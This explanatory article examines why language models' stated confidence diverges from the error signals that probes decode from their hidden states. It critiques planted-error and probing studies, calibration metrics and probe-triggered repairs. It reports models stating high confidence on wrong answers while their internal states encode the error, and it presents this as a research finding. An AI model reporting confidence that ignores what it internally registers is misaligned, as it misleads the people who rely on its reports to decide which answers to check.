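# Why language models' stated confidence differs from their internal signals of error

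## What stated confidence and internal error signals are, and how each is scored

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. When asked how sure it is of an answer, it writes a number or a phrase, which is called its stated or verbalised confidence. People use this to decide which answers to check, so it ought to drop when the answer is wrong, but often it barely does. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) had models work through mathematics problems step by step and collected a confidence rating out of 5 for each solution. The average rating was 4.87 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. Yet when a simple classifier read one model's activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to its next token) for a right and a wrong solution, it gave the wrong one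 the higher error score about 95% of the time. The activations therefore carried information about errors that the model's stated confidence barely reflected.

### Where to look for confidence

The most direct place is the text. A researcher can ask for a percentage, or for a phrase from a fixed list. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, offered models a list running from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance" and used a survey of 123 people to turn each phrase into a probability. A program that has to act on the confidence needs something stricter: a structured confidence format, meaning a required field with a fixed scale. Suppose the question is what an 80-pound jacket costs after a 15% reduction, and the model must fill in two fields and write nothing else:

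```
answer: 66
confidence (whole number from 0 to 10): 10
```

The right answer is 68. The second line gives no hint of the slip, and the form leaves no room for a hedge in words. (The example is invented, but real templates look much like it. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023) includes prompts with a slot for "a number between 0 to 10".)

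Token probabilities are a second source of internal error signals. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each token it could write next, and researchers can combine these probabilities into a single score for the whole answer. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, compute six such scores. Three are the average negative log-probability of the tokens the model wrote, the lowest probability of the top token at any step, and the average gap between the two most likely tokens. The other three use entropy, $H(p_t) = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$, which is high when the probability at step $t$ is spread over many candidate tokens $v$.

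All these scores are limited because they measure uncertainty about wording rather than about whether a claim is true. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) points out that when a claim has many paraphrases, each may have a low probability, whether or not the claim itself is in doubt. A false sentence can also have a high probability. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which each word is predictable from the ones before it.

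Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, partly avoid this problem with a method they call P(True). They show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "True" as the score. This is still a token probability, but it applies to a judgement about the answer rather than to the answer's phrasing.

Hidden states lie further in. A hidden state is the vector of numbers, often several thousand long, that the network computes at a given layer and text position. There is good reason to look there. *What do your logits know?* (2026) summarises a line of work in which researchers recovered things from hidden states that the next-token predictions did not contain, including, in some cases, the correct answer to a question the model had got wrong. The usual instrument is a linear probe. Researchers collect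 hidden states from many answers, label each one (1 if the answer was wrong, 0 if it was right) and fit a logistic regression:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state after rescaling, $\mathbf{w}$ holds one learned weight for each of its numbers, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. The language model does not change. Researchers typically fit a probe at many layers, keep the layer that does best in cross-validation, and score the probe on new examples. Yuan and colleagues fitted theirs on 100 problems and evaluated it on 200 others. The formula is deliberately linear because, as Goel and colleagues argue, a more flexible classifier might reach high accuracy through complicated boundaries that correspond to no particular direction in the activations. A linear probe works only if wrong and right cases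 lie roughly on opposite sides of a flat surface.

Papers that report "error detection" may mean either of two tasks, depending on what the probe's training labels record. In corruption detection, researchers plant a mistake in the text the model is working from and train the probe to tell corrupted text from clean text. In failure prediction, they train the probe to tell whether the model's final answer will be wrong. A model can recover from a planted mistake, and it can also make mistakes on clean text, so a probe may be excellent at corruption detection and useless at failure prediction.

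*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that the standard interface "exports only the final text", so most users can see a model's stated confidence but not its internal signals. Probing those signals requires the model's weights or some other access to its activations, which is why most probe results concern open models, often small ones. In practice, people therefore rely on stated confidence more than its track record would justify.

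### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two ways, and it can have either without the other. Calibration is agreement with the actual success rate: of the answers to which a model gives 80%, 80% should be right. In symbols, $\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$ for every $p$. The common summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $N$ answers into bands by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and weights each gap by the number of answers $n_b$ in the band:

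$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

A score of zero means perfect calibration. Papers calculate the score differently, so small differences between published figures mean little. For example, Kadavath and colleagues use ten bands with equal numbers of predictions in each, while Tian and colleagues describe a squared gap.

Discrimination is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a much friendlier definition than its name. Pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random; AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

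$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means the scores tend to rank answers in the wrong order. These values mean the same thing for a probe that scores wrongness, except that the two classes swap places. Ties rarely matter for probes, whose scores are continuous, but they matter a great deal for stated confidence, because models often repeat the same number. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every stated confidence leaves it unchanged but may greatly change ECE.

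A model that is right 70% of the time and states 70% on every answer has an ECE of zero, which is perfect calibration, because all its answers fall in one band and the gap in that band is zero. But its AUROC is 0.5, because every pair of answers ties, so its stated confidence can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues make the same point in a footnote about a system that guesses at random on two-way questions and always outputs 50%.

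Xiong and colleagues report a real example, in which GPT-4 answered grade-school word problems with 93.6% accuracy and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was 0.064, close to the best possible score of 0, but only because it got most of the problems right. A third measure, the Brier score, partly guards against this. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so it rewards both calibration and discrimination.

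Stated confidence can rank many pairs correctly even when its averages are as close as the opening figures of 4.87 and 4.55 out of 5. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, it has an AUROC of 0.674, level with the log-probability of the solution (0.676) and not far behind P(True) (0.721). The probe does much better, at 0.953. Stated confidence therefore carries some information, although Yuan and colleagues call it "uninformative" in their overview.

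### Few values and no information are different faults

Models bunch their confidence reports on a few values of the scale, which is called discretisation. In its extreme form, binary collapse, nearly every report falls at one end of the scale or the other. Goel and colleagues reported that models forced into a structured format used only two values, and that the error rates at those values were indistinguishable. These are separate findings, because a model could use only two values and still be wrong more often at one than at the other.

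Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. In its confidence field it writes 0 on 200 answers and 10 on the other 800. Read 0 as 0% and 10 as 100%, and consider two ways the errors might fall:

| | Answers | Wrong, case A | Wrong, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports 0 | 200 | 60 (30%) | 160 (80%) |
| Model reports 10 | 800 | 240 (30%) | 140 (17.5%) |
| ECE | | 0.38 | 0.18 |
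| AUROC | | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Information about correctness | | 0 bits | 0.20 bits |

In case A, the error rate is the same at both values. Right and wrong answers are equally likely to get a report of 10, so AUROC is 0.5 and the report doesn't help a reader tell whether an answer is right.

In case B, 160 of the 300 wrong answers (53%) have a value of 0, and 660 of the 700 right answers (94%) have a value of 10. A random right answer therefore has a higher value than a random wrong one with probability 0.94 × 0.53, or about 0.50. The two tie with probability 0.47, and adding half of that (0.24) to 0.50 gives about 0.74.

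The last row of the table is mutual information, the amount by which the report reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. With 30% errors, the uncertainty starts at 0.88 bits, and in case B the report lowers it to 0.68 on average. That is a reduction of 0.20 bits, compared with 0.45 if all 200 zeros had been on wrong answers. Someone with time to check 200 answers would find 160 mistakes by checking the zeros in case B, but only 60 in case A, the same number they could expect from checking 200 answers at random.

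Bad calibration in case B is also easy to repair. Anyone with a sample of marked answers can replace 0 with 20% and 10 with 82.5%, which brings ECE to zero and leaves AUROC where it was. The same repair in case A replaces both values with 70%, and the result is the useless constant model from before. (The Brier scores after repair are 0.15 for case B and 0.21 for case A, so that measure does register the difference.)

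Judging whether a model's reports are informative therefore requires the error rate at each value, not just a count of the values it uses. Goel and colleagues measure collapse as the share of reports that are at most 0.05 or at least 0.95 after division by 10, which on a whole-number scale means exactly 0 or 10. By that measure, a model that always wrote 10 would count as fully collapsed, as would one that used both 0 and 10. Error rates that are "indistinguishable" may also still differ. With 200 and 800 answers, sampling noise could easily hide a true difference of a few percentage points, and with only a handful of reports at one end of the scale, it could hide a much larger one.

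### What "the model knows" can mean

Goel and colleagues describe their result as "knowing but not saying", and Yuan and colleagues write of models that "internally detect" their own errors. Such phrases can mean three different things, each of which needs its own kind of evidence: that the information is decodable, that the model uses it, or that the model can report it.

Information is decodable if a probe can read it from the hidden states. A probe can establish only this, by doing well on examples it was not fitted to. A network may carry information that no later step uses, such as the "leftover" information from earlier processing described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research. The philosophical paper *Representation in large language models* (2025) similarly distinguishes information that a probe can decode from information that later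 layers can exploit. It also cautions that a probe's failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent. The 95% figure from Yuan and colleagues is evidence of decodability.

To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change it in the hidden state and check whether the output changes as expected. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the need for this evidence as a general problem for probing, which relies on a correlation between activity and some fact, not on the activity's role in the system. Neither of the 2026 papers claims to show that the model uses the signal, though their vocabulary may suggest it. Goel and colleagues claim "decodability, not causation", and the subtitle of Yuan and colleagues' paper calls the signal "diagnostic, not causal".

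Even when a model uses information about its errors, it may not report that information. It could notice a planted error, correct for it, and still state the same confidence of 10 it always gives. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found a linear signal for accuracy and another for stated confidence in three open models. The two were orthogonal, so moving along one direction does not change the position along the other. A model could therefore encode a decent estimate of its chance of being right and state a number that has little to do with it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) calls this kind of mismatch a "readout failure". That description may be right, but it assumes that some pathway should carry the signal to the output, and a probe result cannot show that such a pathway exists.

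A model might also state confidence figures that score well without drawing on any knowledge of its own errors. Lin and colleagues concede that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, and Kadavath and colleagues that a model trained to predict its own success might only be learning how hard a question is in general. Good scores for stated confidence show that the number is useful, but not where it comes from.

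### Early history, 2022–2023

The first studies tested models that have long since been replaced, so their numbers are only of historical interest. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied token probabilities, rather than stated confidence, in models of up to 52 billion parameters. They found that the probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and that P(True) could separate the models' right answers from their wrong ones. The same year Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to write a confidence such as "61%" after its answers to arithmetic questions, using its average accuracy on each type of sum as the training target. After training on addition and subtraction, its stated confidence had a lower squared error than its log-probabilities on questions with several right answers (22.0 against 37.4, on a scale of 100). On multiplication and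 division, its stated confidence had the higher error (15.5 against 10.4).

In 2023 Tian and colleagues turned to chat models fine-tuned on human feedback and found that simply asking for a confidence usually gave better calibration than the models' own answer probabilities, which they had to estimate from repeated samples for want of access. Often it cut ECE by half. Xiong and colleagues were less encouraging: stated confidence sat mostly between 80% and 100%, and its average AUROC over eight datasets was 0.513 for GPT-3 and 0.627 for GPT-4. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the headline of the one concerns calibration and the complaint of the other is mostly about discrimination. (Tian and colleagues do report an "AUC", but it is the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, and one cannot set it beside an AUROC.)

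## The planted-error experiment in which stated confidence collapsed to two values

The claim that models use only two confidence values comes from an experiment in which models had to build on text that already contained a mistake. Coding agents and similar systems often face this situation because they read their own earlier output, so a wrong result at one step becomes an input to the next. To reproduce this in a controlled setting, Goel and colleagues generated multi-step arithmetic problems and planted wrong answers in the early steps. They then compared what a probe could read from the models' hidden states with the answers and confidence scores the models wrote.

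### One problem in its clean and corrupted versions

A program used 12 templates to produce 500 math word problems of two to four steps, on topics such as percentages, rates and compound interest. It took the numbers from fixed lists and calculated every intermediate result exactly, so nobody had to mark anything by hand. Each problem has one clean worked solution, or trace, and one to three corrupted traces, depending on its length. That makes 1,400 traces: 500 clean, 500 with an error in the first step, 250 with an error in the second and 150 with an error in the third.

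Here is an invented problem on the same pattern. A jacket costs 80 pounds, a shop takes 15% off, and a customer buys three. The first step is to find the reduced price, 68 pounds, and the second is to find the total, 204 pounds. In the clean version, the model sees the question, an earlier reply that gives 68 pounds, and a request for the next step. The corrupted version differs only in the earlier reply, which contains one of five kinds of error:

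| Kind of error | Price in the earlier reply | Total if the model builds on it |
|---|---|---|
| Off by one | 69 pounds | 207 pounds |
| Wrong operator (adds the discount) | 92 pounds | 276 pounds |
| Wrong unit | 68 pence | 204 pence |
| Wrong magnitude (ten times too large) | 680 pounds | 2,040 pounds |
| Wrong percentage base (85% off, not 15%) | 12 pounds | 36 pounds |

A model given 69 may triple it and answer 207, or it may go back to the question and answer 204. Goel and colleagues call a trace degraded if the model gets the clean version right and the corrupted version wrong, meaning that the planted error caused the wrong answer.

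The experiment tested five model variants: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B in its ordinary mode, and Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, where it writes out its reasoning before answering. Each problem came in three conditions: clean, corrupted, and corrupted with a request for a confidence score.

The number of problems behind the results on answers and confidence seems to be much smaller than 500. The paper gives 258 outputs for each ordinary model, which is 86 problems in three conditions. The four accuracy figures it prints for Qwen3-4B also fit a total of 86: 29.1% is 25 problems, 27.9% is 24, 12.8% is 11 and 1.2% is one. (The figure of 86 is an inference, as the paper doesn't state it.)

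### How well the probe detected the corruption

Goel and colleagues fitted a linear probe at every layer in two ways, using either the hidden state at the last token of the prompt or the average over all its tokens, and kept the combination that detected corruption best. They then scored it on corruption detection, over all traces, and on failure prediction, over the corrupted traces only. If $s$ is the probe's score,

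$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{detect}} = \Pr\bigl[s(\text{corrupted}) > s(\text{clean})\bigr]$$

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{fail}} = \Pr\bigl[s(\text{degraded}) > s(\text{corrupted but not degraded})\bigr]$$

For each model, the table below gives the probe's better detection score, its failure-prediction score, and the best detection score among the signals computed from token probabilities.

| Model | Detection, probe | Failure prediction, probe | Detection, best token-probability signal |
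|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.49 | 0.574 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.997 | 0.53 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.51 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 0.993 | 0.47 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 0.989 | 0.50 | 0.694 |

Two checks support the near-perfect detection scores. The probe could have succeeded by remembering problems if versions of the same problem appeared in both the training and test data, but AUROC moved by at most 0.003 when Goel and colleagues kept all versions of a problem on the same side of the split. They also trained the probe on four kinds of error and tested it on the fifth, which it would fail if it had only learned what one kind, such as a tenfold error, looks like. AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every model and every kind of error. Off-by-one errors, where the planted value looks most like the right one, were usually the hardest to detect.

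Neither check, however, rules out a fairly shallow explanation. Even when the training and test problems differ, they use the same 12 templates and the same lists of numbers, so a probe could learn which intermediate values usually appear in clean text. In the test on unseen kinds of error, the clean traces were "pooled across splits". If that means the same clean traces were used for both training and testing, a probe with thousands of weights could have memorised them. Goel and colleagues note that digits, units, magnitude and length all correlate with the label.

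The results at layer 0 strengthen this suspicion. Layer 0 holds the raw embeddings, the fixed vectors for each token before the network processes them. A probe on the last token has an AUROC of exactly 0.500 there, as expected if clean and corrupted prompts end in the same token. But a probe on the average over all tokens reaches about 0.91. That average records little more than which tokens the text contains, so much of the corruption must be detectable without any arithmetic.

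Goel and colleagues explain the 0.91 by saying that the average includes tokens that come after the network processed the error. That can't be right for embeddings of the prompt, because the network hasn't processed anything yet. It could be right if the average also included text the model had generated, but then the probe's result would depend partly on the model's answer.

Last-token probes make most of their gain between layer 0 and layer 1, where AUROC rises by 0.38 to 0.41. The last token's embedding carries no information from earlier tokens, so this gain shows that the network has moved some of that information to the last token. Goel and colleagues attribute the signal to computation, but a single layer is unlikely to check a multi-step percentage calculation, and moving token information would be enough to explain an AUROC of about 0.9. The later rise to 0.99 may reflect a real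 comparison between the numbers, but the experiment doesn't isolate that comparison.

The comparison with token probabilities is also less even than it appears in the table. Each of the six signals is a single untrained number computed from the model's output, whereas the probe has 2,048 to 4,096 fitted weights and reads the prompt, which contains the error. One of the six, peak entropy, has an AUROC of exactly 0.500 for both tasks on both Llama models. A continuous measure should almost never score exactly 0.500, so a fault in the code may have made it constant. In thinking mode, peak entropy scores 0.308 for detection, which is as informative as 0.692 but with the direction reversed.

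### Why detection did not predict failure

A good corruption detector need not predict failure. In the jacket example, the model reads the same 69 whether it goes on to answer 204 or 207. A perfect detector gives both traces a high score, and if all the scores are about equally high, they can't separate the two outcomes. The answer depends on whether the model builds on the planted number or recalculates it. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) similarly distinguishes the first invalid step in a solution from the step that decides its failure, which depends on how the model would continue from each point. A detector that correctly classified every step as valid or invalid could still miss the deciding step.

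The failure-prediction scores of 0.47 to 0.53 fit this account, but they rest on little data. Only a problem solved in its clean version can produce a degraded trace, and ordinary models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, or about 20 to 27 out of 86. In thinking mode, Qwen3-4B solved 11 clean problems and one corrupted one, so there must have been 10 or 11 degraded traces. With 10 degraded traces among 86, an AUROC near 0.5 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.19 either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest ability to predict failure.

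The label itself is also narrower than "failure prediction" suggests. By the formula in the paper, every corrupted trace that isn't degraded counts as a negative case, including those where the model got both versions wrong. For Qwen3-4B in ordinary mode, the accuracy figures imply at least 37 such traces out of 86. The formula thus puts many wrong answers on the same side as the right ones, and the probe's score shows whether it can predict harm from the planted error, not whether it can predict a wrong answer. (Possibly Goel and colleagues left out the problems that the model couldn't solve, since they describe the target as failure on "an otherwise-solvable problem". In that case the scores rest on fewer than 30 traces per model.)

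Grading may also have hidden some of the harm, because an answer counts as right if it is within 1% of the true value. If the jacket cost 800 pounds, an off-by-one error would change the reduced price from 680 to 681 and the total from 2,040 to 2,043, which would still count as right.

More important, Goel and colleagues trained their probe to detect corruption and chose its layer for the same purpose, then scored it on predicting failure. They never trained a probe to predict failure itself. A chance-level result shows that this one direction in the activations doesn't predict failure, but another direction might. Probes trained on models' own mistakes, such as the one from Yuan and colleagues, have done far better.

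There is some evidence of such a direction for planted errors too. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted false sums such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the reasoning of four open models and let them continue. They then fitted a probe to separate corrupted runs that still ended in the right answer from ordinary correct runs, and its AUROC was at least 0.996 for every model. The probe could have reached that score by detecting only the corruption, but they also found distinct hidden states when they compared corrupted runs that recovered with corrupted runs that didn't. Unlike in the arithmetic experiment, they took the hidden states from the final answer, when the model had already recovered or failed. A monitor meant to prevent failures would need the signal earlier.

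Goel and colleagues also preregistered the hypothesis that the persistence of the probe's signal, meaning the share of steps at which it exceeds a threshold, would predict failure better than the signal's highest value at any step. Neither measure separated degraded traces from the others in any model, and they report the hypothesis as refuted, though the paper gives no figures for this. The result isn't surprising. In their examples, the signal crosses the threshold once the planted number enters the running average and stays above it for the rest of the text, so persistence can't vary much.

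### The collapse to two values

For the confidence condition, Goel and colleagues asked for a score $v$ out of 10 and divided it by 10 to get $c$. Their collapse rate is the share of reports at either end of the scale:

$$\text{collapse rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[c_i \le 0.05 \ \text{or}\ c_i \ge 0.95\bigr]$$

They then compared the share of wrong answers at the two ends.

This is the right comparison to make, but the paper doesn't report the results. It gives no collapse rate, no count of the reports at each end and neither of the two error rates for any model. The paper appears to exist in only one version as of October 2026, and it links to no code, data or pre-registration that would supply the missing figures, so the study's best-known result is harder to check than its other results.

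Some kind of collapse is plausible. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, and larger models also mostly report a few values. But if most of the reports in this experiment were 10s, we could learn very little from comparing the error rates. For example, if 78 of 86 reports were 10 and the other eight were 0, with about three quarters of the answers wrong, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two error rates would be about 32 percentage points. With an equal split of 43 and 43, it would still be about 18 points.

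For Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, comparing the error rates at confidence 0 and 10 is uninformative. The model got one corrupted problem right, and asking for confidence didn't improve accuracy in any model. Almost every answer was wrong, so both error rates would be close to 100% however well or badly the model chose between 0 and 10.

A deeper problem with the design is that Goel and colleagues asked models for their confidence only when the context was corrupted, so we can't tell whether a model would have reported a higher number on the clean version of the same problem. Comparing the two is the most direct test of whether the corruption signal reaches stated confidence, and it needs only one extra condition.

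Equal error rates at low and high stated confidence can't replace that test. A model could report its internal corruption signal faithfully, giving a low number when the signal is strong and a high one when it is weak. If the signal doesn't predict which answers will be wrong, the reports won't either, and the error rates will be equal. (The paper shows this lack of prediction only for degraded traces, so extending it to wrong answers in general is an assumption.) A model that ignored the signal could produce the same result. Equal error rates would therefore show that the reports are useless for finding wrong answers, but not that the model fails to report a signal it has.

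The corruption also should not have changed a well-calibrated report by much. Goel and colleagues put the loss of accuracy from the planted errors at 4 to 8 percentage points for the ordinary models, but their table shows a loss of only 1.2 points for Qwen3-4B, from 29.1% to 27.9%. On a scale from 0 to 10, the ideal report for that model would be 3 in both conditions. A model that wrote 10 would be badly overconfident on the clean problems too, so the planted error would explain little of its overconfidence. To test whether a model can report the corruption, one would have to ask about it directly, for example whether the earlier reply contains a mistake, because confidence in the final answer is only loosely connected to the corruption.

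The authors interpret stated confidence as a "binary plausibility filter", meaning that the model judges whether its answer looks reasonable without reviewing the steps that led to it. Such a filter should give low confidence when a planted error makes the answer absurd, such as a jacket for 680 pounds, and high confidence when the answer is off by one. The hypothesis is sensible and their data could test it, but the paper doesn't break confidence down by kind of error. Implausible answers are also presumably wrong more often than plausible ones, so if the error rates at the two confidence values really are equal, the filter either isn't operating or works very poorly.

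The authors treat the models' failure to express uncertainty as further evidence for the gap. None of the ordinary models hedged in any of its 258 outputs or volunteered a confidence score, and thinking mode hedged in only 1% to 2% of cases. But Qwen3-4B's ordinary answers to the corrupted problems averaged only 18.4 tokens, about the length of a short sentence, and the ordinary models used no overconfident language either. It seems more likely that they were giving bare answers than hiding doubts.

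### Thinking mode and very short outputs

Goel and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B's two modes to test whether reasoning at length closes the gap between what a probe can detect and what the model outputs. The last-token probe scored 0.990 in ordinary mode and 0.989 in thinking mode, but accuracy was much lower in thinking mode. On clean problems, the model got 29.1% right in ordinary mode but only 12.8% in thinking mode. With a planted error, the two figures were 27.9% and 1.2%. They conclude that the model still encodes the error while its output gets worse. They add that the comparison doesn't isolate an effect on what the model outputs, because accuracy also fell on clean problems.

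The stable probe score follows almost automatically from the design. According to the paper, the hidden states come from the prompt, which the model processes before it writes any reasoning, so nothing it writes afterward could change them. Both modes use the same weights and nearly the same prompt, so their hidden states should be nearly the same. In both checks on the probe, the figures for the two modes are identical to three decimal places.

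The most likely explanation for the fall in accuracy is that the outputs were cut off. They averaged 89.5 tokens on corrupted problems, which is about five times the ordinary length but very short for a model that reasons before it answers. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the larger Qwen3-8B under different token limits on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With a limit of 256 tokens, 98.6% of the thinking outputs were cut off and accuracy was 18.0%, compared with 87.5% without thinking. Thinking mode caught up only at a limit of 2,048 tokens, when it used 744 on average.

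Harder problems need even more tokens. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B's score on competition mathematics fell 30.5 percentage points when its limit dropped from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048. The lower limit cut off 93.3% of outputs. The model's developer, Qwen, allowed at least 32,768 tokens in most of its own tests of a later thinking version.

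Truncation remains a suspicion, because Goel and colleagues don't report their output limit. Short replies earlier in the context might also have led the model to think briefly. But something about the set-up evidently lowered the model's accuracy. In the experiment by Phan and colleagues, the same Qwen3-4B got about 96% of GSM8K problems right when it could reason without interference. After they planted an arithmetic error in its reasoning, it openly corrected the error in 42.7% of cases and reached the right answer without a visible correction in another 20.1%. Its total of 62.8% compares with 1.2% in Goel and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different problems and placed the error differently (in the model's own reasoning for Phan and colleagues, in an earlier reply for Goel and colleagues), but neither difference looks large enough to explain the gap.

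Truncation could even reverse the paper's conclusion. A model that notices the planted error may stop to check it, write more, and hit the limit before answering. Its accuracy would then fall most on corrupted problems because it had noticed the error and begun to say so. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened, but reading the transcripts would quickly show whether it did.

The low accuracy of the ordinary models is harder to explain. They scored only 23% to 31% on short arithmetic problems with the first step already done. The very short answers may again be part of the reason, since they leave hardly any room for working. Because the models failed most of the problems even without a planted error, this is a weak setting for studying the harm an error does.

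### Three repairs triggered by the probe

A detector that can't predict failure might still be useful if it shows when to step in. Goel and colleagues let the probe trigger a repair whenever its score passed the threshold that best separated clean from corrupted traces, up to three times per trace. They tried three kinds:

- Reprompting adds a fixed instruction to recheck the work.
- Replacing the prior step makes the model generate the previous reply again, and the new reply takes the place of the suspect one.
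- Branch-and-pick samples four possible next steps at different levels of randomness and keeps the one with the lowest error score from the probe.

The most detailed results are for Qwen2.5-3B, on 65 traces. "Rescued" means that a wrong final answer became right, and "broken" means the reverse:

| Kind of error | Traces | Replacing the prior step: rescued / broken | Branch-and-pick: rescued / broken |
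|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 16 | 7 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Off by one | 13 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 0 |
| Wrong magnitude | 9 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 0 |
| Wrong operator | 16 | 5 / 4 | 1 / 0 |
| Wrong percentage base | 11 | 2 / 4 | 0 / 1 |
| Total | 65 | 21 / 16 | 4 / 1 |

Replacing the prior step has the larger net gain on this model (five answers, against three for branch-and-pick), but it also breaks many more answers, and nearly all its gain comes from wrong-unit errors. The authors prefer branch-and-pick because it rarely breaks correct answers. On Llama-3.1-8B it fixed four answers and broke none, which they present as its best result. That could be luck, since a method equally likely to fix or break an answer would produce four fixes in a row one time in 16. Branch-and-pick also takes about ten times as much compute for inference.

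It is also unclear how much the probe contributes to branch-and-pick. Regenerating a step may fix an error even if the choice among the candidates is random, and the paper reports no comparison with a random choice. It describes a test that varies the number of candidates, including just one, but gives no results. When Yuan and colleagues chose among whole solutions, picking the one with the lowest error score did no better than picking at random, and much worse than taking the most common answer.

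Replacing the prior step reduced the share of corrupted traces on which the probe fired from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy didn't rise in proportion. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that whatever the probe detects isn't the immediate cause of the wrong answers. This result fits the model's low accuracy without planted errors, because removing a planted error can't help with a problem the model would have got wrong anyway.

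The paper reports conflicting results for reprompting. According to its abstract, reprompting broke right answers about as often as it fixed wrong ones, but the detailed results show no answers broken or fixed in any of the 65 traces. It would be odd for an added instruction to leave every outcome unchanged, so the model may have ignored it, or a fault may have kept it out of the prompt. Reprompting did improve a model's answers in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), where Sun and colleagues chose which steps to send back using probes that predicted the model's own arithmetic errors with over 90% accuracy.

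## Probes that predict a model's own mistakes

Goel and colleagues trained their probe to recognise corrupted text, and it couldn't predict which answers would be wrong. A more direct method is to train the probe on the model's own right and wrong answers. Such probes do predict the model's mistakes, often much better than its stated confidence does, but the size of the advantage varies widely between models and tasks.

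### A probe trained on 100 mathematics problems

Yuan and colleagues used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Their models wrote numbered steps and finished with a line giving the answer. The probe read the hidden state at the last token of each solution. The models rated their confidence from 1 (very uncertain) to 5 (very confident) and had to reply with only the number.

On Qwen2.5-3B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.674 for stated confidence. The next best method after the probe was self-consistency, at 0.823, which samples five solutions and uses the agreement between their answers as the score. Self-consistency needs neither hidden states nor labeled examples, so some of the information missing from stated confidence can be recovered by sampling five answers. CCS, an unsupervised method that searches the hidden states for a direction that behaves like truth,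 reached only 0.718. The probe's advantage therefore seems to depend on its labeled examples, which stated confidence does not use.

Yuan and colleagues also define an "unfaithful region" of solutions with a stated confidence of at least 4 and a probe error score above 0.5. It contains 65% of the wrong solutions. But the model rarely used the lower half of the confidence scale, and the cut-off treats a 4 and a 5 the same.

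Qwen2.5-3B is also one of the most favourable of the nine models. In the table below, the cross-validated scores come from the 100 training problems and the held-out scores from 200 others.

| Model | Problems solved | AUROC, cross-validated | AUROC, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.936 | not reported |
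| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 0.762 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 0.956 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 0.977 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.884 | 0.852 |

The claim that the signal persists at 72 billion parameters rests on a cross-validated score alone. Yuan and colleagues used the same cross-validation to choose the best layer, which tends to flatter the result, and for the 1.5B model the score fell by almost 0.2 on new problems. (For three other models it rose, by between 0.003 and 0.108, so with 100 problems there is plenty of noise in both directions.)

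### Solutions that may have run out of room

Oddly, Qwen2.5-72B solved 33% of the problems, while the much smaller 3-billion-parameter model from the same family solved 53%. Yuan and colleagues list a limit of 512 tokens for reasoning and 1,024 for "full" outputs but don't explain the difference. Either limit is tight for competition mathematics, and a model that writes longer solutions would reach it more often.

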